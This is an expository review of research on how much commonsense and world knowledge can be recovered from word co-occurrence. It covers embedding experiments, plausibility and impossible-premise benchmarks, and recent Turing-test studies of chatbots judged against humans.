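Karkada and colleagues tested whether a program could recover the order of the months without learning it from phrases like "between December and January". They took the 25,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, which contained about 2.7 billion words. They set the score of every pair of months to 0 and kept a list of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their lists came close to the deleted scores.

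Next they discarded most of the vocabulary too, to see which words the circle depended on.

| Words left in the table besides the months | Result with all month–month scores set to 0 |
|---|---|
| The rest of the 25,000 words | Circle in the right order |
| 10 highly seasonal words | Circle in the right order |
| The 100 most seasonal words | Close match to the original circle |
| The number words "one" to "seventeen" | Months in the wrong order |

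Adding helper words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. The number words are a useful control. They show that the calculation doesn't produce the circle by itself, since the months fall into disorder when the helper words are unrelated to the time of year.

The experiment has weaknesses. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by checking which words' associations rose and fell with the calendar, so the selection already used the order of the months. That affects the tests with 10 and 100 words but not the one with the full vocabulary. They also describe the deletion as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually overwrote cells in the table, so a sentence about a ski season that lasts from December to January would still have added to both months' scores with "ski". And the vocabulary presumably still contained abbreviations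 such as "Jan" and "Dec", which could have preserved some of the direct evidence.

Van Paridon and colleagues avoided the problem with sentences in their experiment on colour words by deleting whole sentences and retraining the embedding. There too, direct pairings mattered less than linking words such as "ice", which connects "blue" with "cold" as "ski" connects the winter months.

### Why a few missing cells matter so little

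The deletion changed 144 of the table's 625 million cells. Changing so few cells could still do a lot of damage if they were the ones that mattered, so the proportion alone doesn't explain the result.

This happens because a month's position depends on its whole row. Suppose 2,000 words are seasonal, including the months, with half belonging to winter and half to summer. Every pair from the same season scores 0.5, and every pair from opposite seasons scores −0.5. The table then has one seasonal component, with a weight of 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000. December's position on that component is a sum over all 2,000 cells in its row, so deleting the 12 month cells reduces the sum by 0.6 percent and moves December by about that much.

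By Weyl's inequality, changing a table can't change any component's weight by more than the largest weight (ignoring its sign) in the table of changes. In the example, the deleted block has a weight of 0.5 × 12 = 6, compared with 1,000 for the seasonal pattern. Whatever the real scores are, the block's weight can't exceed 24, because there are twelve months and every score is between −2 and 2, but the seasonal pattern's weight grows with the number of seasonal words. A related theorem limits how far the words' scores can shift, as long as the component's weight is well separated from the others.

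If only 12 other words were seasonal, the deletion would remove half of December's row, and unrelated patterns in the text could easily obscure the rest. The 10 helper words were enough in the experiment partly because the researchers had removed everything else from the table.

The method recovers facts that affect the counts of many words. It should do badly on a fact about one particular pair of words, since the counts for other words won't make up for the missing one. French and Labiouse's example of a banana split as medicine falls between these cases. Ice cream, tonsils, treats and sick children are all relevant to it, but probably only a few sentences connect them.

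More numbers per word are not always better, either. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that longer lists eventually pick up components that contain only noise, including noise created by the deletion. Compressing the counts into shorter lists loses detail, but it also fills in the gaps.

### Capitals, queens and the tree of life

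Researchers had earlier found the same robustness in analogies. In many embeddings, taking the list of numbers for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether this happens because the program has read sentences that mention kings and queens together. They deleted such sentences from a web collection of about 3 billion words and trained word2vec again, for one type of relation at a time. In one version, they also replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words, so that neither word became rarer.

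| Relation | Correct, full text | Correct, related pairs removed | Correct, removed and replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Capitals of the world (Muscat, Oman) | 49.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| City and US state (Toledo, Ohio) | 14.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Average of six relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% |

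On a second, harder set of 20 relations, the average fell only from 18.3 to 16.2 percent. The deletion hardly affected most relations, but it did hurt capitals. The top answer to "Canberra is to Australia as what is to Spain?" changed from Madrid to Barcelona, with Valencia second and Madrid fifth. The embedding still placed all three as large Spanish cities, which a great many words support. Knowledge of which one is the capital depends much more on a single pair of words, so the deletion damaged it more.

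Korchinski and colleagues propose a theory of why word analogies still work when the scores of related pairs are removed. The theory assumes that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute influences the word's neighbours independently. The effects multiply in the co-occurrence probabilities, so they add up in the PMI, and the main components of the PMI table are the attributes. If +1 means yes, −1 means no and royalty is listed first, king is (1, −1), man is (−1, −1) and woman is (−1, 1). King minus man plus woman is then (1, 1), which is royal and female. When the researchers set the scores of related pairs to 0 in a table of 10,000 Wikipedia words, accuracy on the analogies fell very little.

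A proof of this sort explains real text only if its assumption holds there. An earlier mathematical explanation required the four words in an analogy to be related by paraphrase in a particular way, but Fournier and Dunbar (2021) found in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that real text doesn't have this relation. The theory of attributes is also a simplification, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge, since words such as "bank" have several meanings. Its advantage is that they compared its predictions with data from Wikipedia.

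Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to categories. They measured how far apart words are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with specific kinds such as owls on branches below general ones such as birds. Words that are closer in the tree co-occur more. On their fitted curve, the association falls by about 70 percent with each step through the tree, from 0.57 for "tree" and "plant" (one step) to 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps) and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree" (four steps).

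They proved that in such a table the components with the largest weights separate broad categories, and later ones make finer distinctions. In their example, the first component is roughly the same for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet matched the prediction much better than the same trees with shuffled labels. This held for word2vec embeddings and Gemma 2B, although the researchers left out words with more than one meaning among their candidates.

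Kim and colleagues proposed that blind people infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Word co-occurrence alone contains much of the hierarchy of animal kinds, which weakens the idea that someone must first learn the categories in some other way. It doesn't supply the reasoning from kind to appearance.

### Places and dates from averaged words

Months and animals are small sets of common words. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied tens of thousands of places and historical figures. They could predict where a place is and when a person lived from the numbers inside Meta's Llama-2 language models, and they described these abilities as basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this is possible with static embeddings.

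In a method called decoding, the researcher takes a list of numbers for each place, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict its latitude. A program chooses the weights that work best on places whose latitude it has, and the researcher then tests them on other places. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

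Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of 39,585 places and 37,539 people, and represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors. Predicting from these averages gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. The language model Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78. So word associations account for a good part of the result, but not all of it.

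Some of the difference comes from ambiguous names. The average of the vectors for "San" and "Jose" is the same for the city in California and the capital of Costa Rica. Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the places and people that have such a vector. The last column is the median error for places.

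| Representation | Latitude $R^2$ | Longitude $R^2$ | Year of death $R^2$ | Typical error, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the identified place or person | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km |
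| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

Once someone has matched each name to the right place or person, static vectors, which represent each name as a fixed list of numbers, predict coordinates about as well as Pythia and dates about as well as Llama-2. Barenholtz points out that this comparison favors the static vectors, because the language models had to identify what each name referred to, and the lists of places and people came from the same Wikipedia on which the static vectors were trained. For places, however, Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the static vectors'.

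None of the scores in the table requires a detailed map. Placing every place at the average position for its true country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. Knowing only the century of a person's death gives almost 1.00. Barenholtz therefore also measured whether the decoders put places in the right order within a country, and people within a century. Llama-2's correlation within countries was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and GloVe's was about 0.06. Within centuries, no correlation exceeded about 0.14.

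Llama-2 seems to hold more local detail than those figures suggest. When Barenholtz removed from the model's numbers everything that a place's country could predict and fitted a new decoder to the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The usual decoder is probably fitted mostly to getting the country right, since that improves the overall score. Removing whatever the static GloVe vectors could also predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of the local detail is therefore missing from GloVe.

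The harshest test left out an entire continent when fitting the weights. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average, including Llama-2, whose typical longitude error for the Americas was about 150 degrees. Leaving out a period of history was less damaging for the language models, which scored 0.11 and 0.19, while the static vectors all scored below 0. A representation with a proper map of the world should do better on a missing continent, although this is difficult for a decoder fitted only on the other continents.

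Barenholtz also looked for words that correlate with a place's position, and found indirect evidence like "ski" and "snow". Names of places further east were closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Names of southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". No single word's correlation with a coordinate exceeded about 0.45, and none of the words directly gives a place's location, but a decoder can add up hundreds of such clues.

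These results seem to conflict with Karkada and colleagues' tidy curve of years. The likely reason is that indirect evidence works well when there is a lot of it, and "1776" is a common word in Wikipedia that appears near many other words, whereas a historical figure's name is often a rare combination of ordinary names.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz repeated the comparison for two claims about inner states. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues had found that the numbers inside 25 language models can be used to distinguish sentences about pain, such as one about a knife slicing into a finger, from sentences about fear, bad news or harmless sensations. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison sentence, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, averaged static vectors 0.85 to 0.88, and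 keyword counts 0.73. The static vectors were much worse at distinguishing pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which the language models did in every case.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues had shown that a language model's internal numbers reveal which emotion a character in a story feels, even if the story never names it. Their stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same instructions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8 percent for guessing. The vector for the emotion word alone, with no example stories, identified it in 28 to 33 percent. Leaving out the word "desperate" does little to hide the emotion when the story describes a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested.

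The result held for ordinary writing too. On Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, the static vectors' AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 after Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym. French had this sort of association in mind, since it concerns how a situation feels and people rarely state it.

### Reading a fact out and using it

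The static vectors are stronger evidence about text than the language models are, because they come from co-occurrence alone. Whatever a decoder finds in them must already be present in patterns of neighbouring words. They also give a minimum estimate of the knowledge in text, because averaging them discards word order and "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Turney's claim that writing contains unstated knowledge therefore holds for approximate locations and dates and for the emotional tone of a situation, but it is much less secure for fine detail within a country or a century.

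Results from static word vectors also weaken a common argument that language models form grounded representations of the real world. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, built a time scale from a few early and late examples and used it to put American presidents' State of the Union addresses into roughly chronological order. They present this as a further sign of grounding. It is hard to know whether they are right without the same test on static vectors, since speeches from 1988 and 2019 differ in vocabulary anyway. Barenholtz recommends this comparison for every study of this kind.

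Decoding also can't show that a model uses what the decoder finds. Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers for a city, 3 and 48, and the second is its latitude. If the next layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0 and adds the results, it gets 3 whatever the latitude. A decoder could recover the latitude perfectly, yet nothing the network does would depend on it. To find out whether a model uses a number, a researcher has to change it and see if the model's behaviour changes. Sofroniew and Tagliabue and their colleagues reported such effects for emotion and pain, but static vectors have no behaviour to compare with these effects. Karkada and colleagues also cite studies in which language models use the circular arrangement of months to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

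The decoder also adds knowledge that people supplied. Barenholtz's weights came from tens of thousands of places with known coordinates. Semantic projection needs only a few words for each end of a scale, which may be why it is a better guide to French's questions. A machine in French's test would get neither the coordinates nor the scale words, and would have to turn its associations into an answer by itself.

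## Tests that word association alone should fail

French and Labiouse doubted that word associations could ever be enough to answer subcognitive questions. Their rebuttal to Turney relied mostly on the errors of one program, but in another paper they named four problems for any program that relies on co-occurrence. Such programs treat words as indivisible, so they cannot detect the "ugly" in "Flugly", and they lack what people learn by living in the world. The other two problems concern how people see one thing as another.

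Programs that rely on word association alone have two problems judging similarity. First, similarity changes with purpose. *Constraint on covariation* (Glenberg and Mehta, 2008) retells French's example of a credit card, which is like a ruler to someone who needs a straight line, like a breeze to someone who fans themselves with it, and like fingernails to someone who scrapes it down a blackboard. A table of associations has only one figure for "credit card" and "ruler", whatever the purpose. Second, these programs miss abstract patterns. A credit card resembles a bad friend because both can get you into trouble, but a writer could describe the two kinds of trouble at length without using the same words.

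Glenberg and Mehta conclude that past uses of a word are unlikely to predict new ones, since people's goals are endless. This is a good objection to relying on how often "credit card" appears near "ruler". It is a weaker objection to relying on text in general, because people do write that credit cards are flat and stiff, and those properties make one usable as a ruler. The difficulty is inferring the use from the properties. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) wrote sentences to test this inference with as little help as possible from word association.

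### A sweater full of leaves

In the first experiment, 24 students read 18 short scenarios. In one, Marissa forgot to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water, depending on the version. Clothes are the obvious choice, leaves are unusual but would work, and water would not. The students rated how much sense each version made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

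Glenberg and Robertson compared these ratings with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which Turney had compared with his own program. They averaged the LSA vectors of the words in each sentence and measured how close that average was to the rest of the scenario. They also measured how close the word that differed, such as "leaves", was to the key word, "pillow". The ratings below come from the students who judged sense first.

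| What Marissa uses | People's rating | LSA, sentence and scenario | LSA, differing word and key word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual thing (clothes) | 6.10 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Something unusual that works (leaves) | 4.32 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Something useless (water) | 1.31 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

This closely resembles French's question about dry leaves as hiding places. Hardly anyone has read about sweaters stuffed with leaves, but people know that leaves are light and soft and that a sweater will hold them. Glenberg and Robertson use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for what an object allows a particular body to do with it. They argue that people judge the sentence by checking whether the affordances of the sweater and the leaves fit together with Marissa's goal. The students also rated how easily they could picture each scene, and these ratings correlated at 0.90 or above with their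 ratings of how much sense the sentences made.

The LSA columns are weaker evidence than they appear, because Glenberg and Robertson wrote the workable and useless versions so that LSA would score them alike. A fairer test is whether, within each version, people gave different ratings to scenarios with higher LSA scores. None of the correlations between LSA scores and ratings was statistically significant, but with only 18 scenarios, a correlation would have had to be nearly 0.5 to be significant.

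The second experiment addressed the possibility that the useless objects were simply odd by putting each one in both a sensible and a senseless sentence. In one scenario, Kate can't reach her ceiling, so she uses a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, which makes sense, or off a floor tile, which doesn't. In the other, she gets down on her hands and knees to scrape off beer stains, and the floor tile is the sensible object. Forty students took part. Those who judged sense first gave the sensible sentences an average rating of 5.34 and the senseless ones 2.25, while the LSA scores were 0.31 and 0.30.

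The third experiment used verbs made from nouns, which is closer to French's invented words. "She booked the leg" makes sense if Lori has a wobbly table and a pile of hardcover books, but not if she is hunting for a textbook and bangs her leg on a chair. Another new verb, "magazined", described a man swatting a fly with a rolled-up magazine. When the story supported the new verbs, 96 percent of students' paraphrases had the intended meaning, compared with 32 percent when it didn't. The two kinds of story were almost equally close to the sentence by LSA's measure.

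Glenberg and Robertson conclude that vectors derived from text can't adequately account for human meaning, because they relate words only to other words. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the method they tested averages the vectors in a sentence and so ignores word order. It gives "she filled the sweater with leaves" the same score as "she filled the leaves with sweater". A method that kept the order might do better with the same text.

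Their broader conclusion rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Stevan Harnad. A traveller who doesn't speak the local language tries to read a sign using a dictionary written entirely in that language. Every definition leads to more unknown words, so the traveller never learns what any of them means. Glenberg and Mehta tried something similar with people. They recorded 29 features of bicycles, scooters, motorcycles and mopeds around a campus, and showed each vehicle as a pattern of highlighted, unnamed buttons. Participants learned which buttons went together but couldn't pick out "two-wheeled vehicles" as the subject from a list of options that included celestial bodies. In another experiment, participants saw names for 14 of the features but still couldn't use the patterns to work out the rest.

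This is decent evidence that people can't get meaning from co-occurrence alone, at least over one session with a few dozen symbols. It is much less relevant to French's test, where the interrogator sends and receives only words. A machine taking that test must relate "leaves", "soft" and "pillow" correctly, but it doesn't have to be able to recognise a leaf.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

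*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* recounts that in 2022 Jones and colleagues tested language models on Glenberg and Robertson's sentences, checking whether the models gave a higher probability to the workable version (leaves) than to the useless one (water). BERT and RoBERTa, the small models that had overrated murder, did not do this consistently. GPT-3 did on average, although its probabilities did not fully account for people's ratings. GPT-3 learned from text alone, so some of what LSA missed was available in writing.

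However, if a model strongly prefers the workable version in six scenarios and slightly prefers the useless one in the other twelve, its average may still favor the workable version. Jones and colleagues did not report how many individual scenarios each model got right. The sentences also match the workable and useless words for how closely they relate to the topic, so they can't show whether a model would still prefer the workable version when the useless word is more closely related.

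*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* tests whether language models rate possible events as more likely than impossible ones, using sentences from earlier reading experiments. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and its last word varies. A doctor is the typical discoverer, while a patient or a guest is unlikely but possible. Medication and a stamp are impossible because neither is alive, but medication is closely related to disease. For each of 154 pairs of English sentences, the researchers checked whether a model gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. They tested dozens of base models, trained only to predict text, with up to 14 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50 percent.

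| Possible and impossible endings | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, stamp | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| doctor, medication | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| patient, medication | 79% | 73% | 79% |
| guest, stamp | 79% | 75% | 77% |
| guest, medication | 31% | 17% | 39% |

In the last row, every model picked the impossible sentence more often than not, with scores from 17 to 43 percent. None scored above 50 percent on 57 similar pairs in Mandarin either. The researchers also tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points during training. Scores on the other comparisons improved with model size and longer training, but no model scored above chance on this one.

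People also tend to anticipate related words, even when those words make no sense in context. In an earlier experiment, people read about someone who visits an art museum and gets in "after waiting in a long ...". "Painting" makes as little sense here as "toothbrush", but people anticipated it more strongly. French's priming tests measure this kind of reaction, so a machine that lacked it would be easier to identify as a machine.

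But people then notice the sentence is nonsense. The probabilities don't show whether a model would notice too, because, as Wagner and Abend argued, a word's probability is not a judgment about whether an event could happen. A model that expects "medication" in a sentence about cures might still answer correctly if asked whether medicines make discoveries. The sentences also cover only one kind of impossibility, lifeless things doing what only living things can do. None depends on how an object could be used, as the sweater example does.

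### Word pairs from personal stories

Word association helps when the right answer is also the more closely related one. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test from 2011, consists of short questions about causes and effects. One says that a man broke his toe and asks whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The test set has 500 questions, and guessing would get half right.

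Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, answered these questions with much the same measure as Turney's. They collected millions of personal stories from blogs and calculated the PMI of word pairs, counting two words as co-occurring if they were within 25 words of each other. To score an answer, they paired each of its words with each word of the question's opening statement and averaged the PMI values. For example, if "toe" and "broke" have an average PMI of 0.7 with "hole" and "sock", and 1.2 with "dropped", "hammer" and "foot", the program chooses the answer with the hammer.

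The program got 65.4 percent of the 500 questions right. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the program clearly beat guessing, but it still got about a third of the questions wrong. Personal stories suit the task because someone who writes about a broken toe usually explains how it happened. But the method doesn't represent causes, so it would give the claim that the broken toe made the man drop the hammer the same score as the claim that dropping the hammer broke his toe.

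Later programs that counted word pairs in more elaborate ways reached about 70 percent. Google's T5, a language model, got about 95 percent in 2019, and later models have come close to the perfect score that people achieve. COPA is therefore no longer useful for telling strong models apart. Its questions have also been public since 2011, so a current model may have been trained on them.

High scores on familiar tests may also not carry over to slightly different ones. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines tests in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to, as well as judgments of how plausible events are. Language models did well on the standard tests but often failed when the conditions changed slightly, in ways that would not be expected to trouble a person.

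### Fifty metres to the car wash

Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed, Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is so short, overlooking that the car has to be there too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 problems of this kind, most of them much longer. Each asks for a plan or a calculation and includes an average of six numbers, but the plan can't work. One person wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. Another plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam whose results are already out. A third wants to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens.

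The funnel is a useless object in Glenberg and Robertson's sense, and the numbers make that harder to notice. Wu and colleagues gave the problems to 12 models and counted an answer as correct only if it said the task was impossible and didn't plan or calculate anyway.

| Model | Correct | Noticed the problem but complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
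| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

Eight of the 12 models scored below 30 percent, and all 12 failed on 207 of the problems. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

These percentages do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept problems that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had answered correctly. They used four of the 12 models, including the two with the highest scores, in this selection, so those models' scores may be low compared with the others'. Stronger models have come out since. No people took the test, so there are no human results to compare with the models'. Nearly everyone would drive to the car wash, but some people would surely start on the arithmetic if the question came with a paragraph of stride lengths, load limits and transport fees.

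Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the problems where a model had noticed the flaw but complied, and gave them to four of the models again in three versions. In one, they hinted that the task might be impossible. In another, they said outright that it contained an impossible premise. In the third, they dropped the story and asked only about the fact, such as whether a funnel can hold sand. The models answered correctly 90 to 99 percent of the time when given the outright statement or asked only about the fact. With the hint, accuracy ranged from 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99 percent for GLM-5.1.

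Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and the misleading framing suppresses it. For these problems that was likely from the start, since the models had already noticed the flaw once. In a better test, the researchers gave two models the whole set with an added instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions allow the task. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9 to 57.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 percent. The instruction contains no facts about funnels or tokens, so the models must already have had the facts they used. But every problem in the set is impossible, so a model that simply objected more often would also score higher. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction makes models object to plans that would work.

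### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A machine may fail one of French's questions because the necessary fact is missing from text, because its method can't extract the fact from text, or because it has the fact but doesn't apply it. Only the first reason would support French's view that experience is indispensable.

LSA's failure on the sweater example seems to come from its method. Text contains a lot about what leaves are like, but LSA's averages can't combine it with what Marissa needs. GPT-3 does better than LSA, which supports this reading, although it was also trained on far more text. The question about a banana split as medicine is probably a similar case. Researchers can test for this kind of failure by training a better method on the same text.

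Machines mostly fail the funnel problems because they do not apply knowledge they have, which a researcher can detect by asking for the same fact more plainly. The difference between lacking knowledge and failing to apply it matters for Turney's claim about what writing contains, but it does not help a machine pass French's test. The interrogator chooses the wording, and a candidate that recommends walking to the car wash has revealed that it is a machine, even if it could explain afterward why that is silly.

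Showing that a fact is missing from text is much harder than showing that it is there, because a failure may always be the fault of the method. Glenberg and Robertson suggest that a light sleeper might doubt a pillow filled with leaves because the crackling would keep them awake. That is a bodily reaction of the kind French had in mind, but someone may well have described it in writing, perhaps in a camping diary. Questions that people answer by trying something with their own fingers are better candidates. To show that a fact is missing, a question would have to be one that people answer alike and that models keep getting wrong, however much text they learn from and however plainly someone asks.

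## Conversation tests with chatbots

French predicted that questioning would expose a machine that had not lived a human life. For decades this was hard to check, because interrogators could spot the available programs without subcognitive questions. Researchers have now run Turing Tests in which people did no better than guessing at telling machines from humans, but none of these tests examined the machines in the way French described.

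### Five minutes with two strangers

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer one. The participants in the first two were 126 students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away.

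Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognize a weak chatbot as a machine. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person.

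| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online recruits, 5 minutes | Online recruits, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

In the five-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 percent of the time overall, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They therefore chose it more often than the real people it competed with. Without the persona, they usually identified it as the machine, and they identified GPT-4o about as often as ELIZA.

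Turing predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70 percent of the time. They were right 27 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 64 percent without it. Both results fit Turing's prediction, but Jones and Bergen don't count the second as a reliable pass.

The interrogators identified ELIZA 77 percent of the time in the shorter games, which suggests that scores near 50 percent did not come from a lack of effort. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be human thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. More time did not help much. In the 15-minute experiment, with 205 new participants, interrogators were right 41 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 44 percent against Llama.

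### What the judges asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 percent. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather, although on French's account questions about feelings and experiences should be the most effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that the training text contains so much about things like being in love, or the wind on one's face, that models can easily imitate it. Turney had made the same argument, but with far weaker evidence about conversation.

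Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. But Jones and Bergen did not assign the questions at random, so the people who used these approaches may have been better judges.

Being able to choose the questions didn't seem to help much either. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), students talked to either a person or a machine, mostly versions of GPT-4o, and 50 other students then read the transcripts. The readers were right 60 percent of the time and the interrogators 64 percent, a difference that could be chance. French's interrogator has to ask the right questions, and ordinary interrogators apparently don't know which those are.

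### Finnish, friends and voices

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a chatbot to fail in Finnish because models have more text to learn from in English than in any other language. Everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language, and in earlier experiments even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Thirty-six people each put written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. The games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes.

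Seventeen final judgments were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided. This is no better than chance, but the sample is small. Excluding the undecided games, the result is compatible with judges being right about 35 to 67 percent of the time.

The judges' most misleading clue was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human. Judges explicitly relied on it in 23 of the 178 question-and-answer rounds, and only 2 of those judgments were correct. Judgments based on the body or the senses were right as often as wrong, but there were only 14. Judgments based on memories, feelings and tastes were right slightly more often than wrong, which gives French's argument a little support.

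Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers. The model used climbing slang fluently and knew the facts, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges who share a physical skill may therefore be better than the general public at spotting a chatbot, as French would expect. Newer models might do better at the climbing test, though.

The Finnish experiment also bears on how much passing the test depends on human coaching. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT write its own persona, and it chose a Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a possible clue.

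*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a different task, passing as a particular person. Its system used ten years of private messages to imitate one of the paper's authors, and friends and colleagues acted as judges. In 7 of 10 rounds, the judges chose the system over a human friend who was also imitating the author, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real author over the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The players discussed set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discouraged unrelated personal questions, whereas French wanted judges to be free to ask about anything.

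Speech seems to make machines easier to detect. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were about 73 percent accurate.

### Why these are not French's test

Jones and Bergen's interrogators had no polled answers to compare with, and no time for the fifty to a hundred questions that French wanted. A typical five-minute conversation contained 8 messages, about four of them from the interrogator, and a typical 15-minute conversation contained 22. The Finnish judges had plenty of time but asked only about five questions each.

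An ordinary interrogator also judges differently from French's, by comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. That idea can be wrong, as the Finnish judges' was, which is how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than real people. French's interrogator would compare the machine's rating of a hospital corridor's smell with the polled average, so slang and missing commas would not help the machine.

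No published study seems to compare a recent language model's answers to subcognitive questions with a profile polled from people. The comparisons with word ratings come closest. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) collected answers from people and from GPT-4 and GPT-5, but had people and models judge which answers were human instead of measuring how far the answers were from a polled average. Testing a model against a polled profile would cost little, since French published many of the questions and a few hundred people could answer them online.

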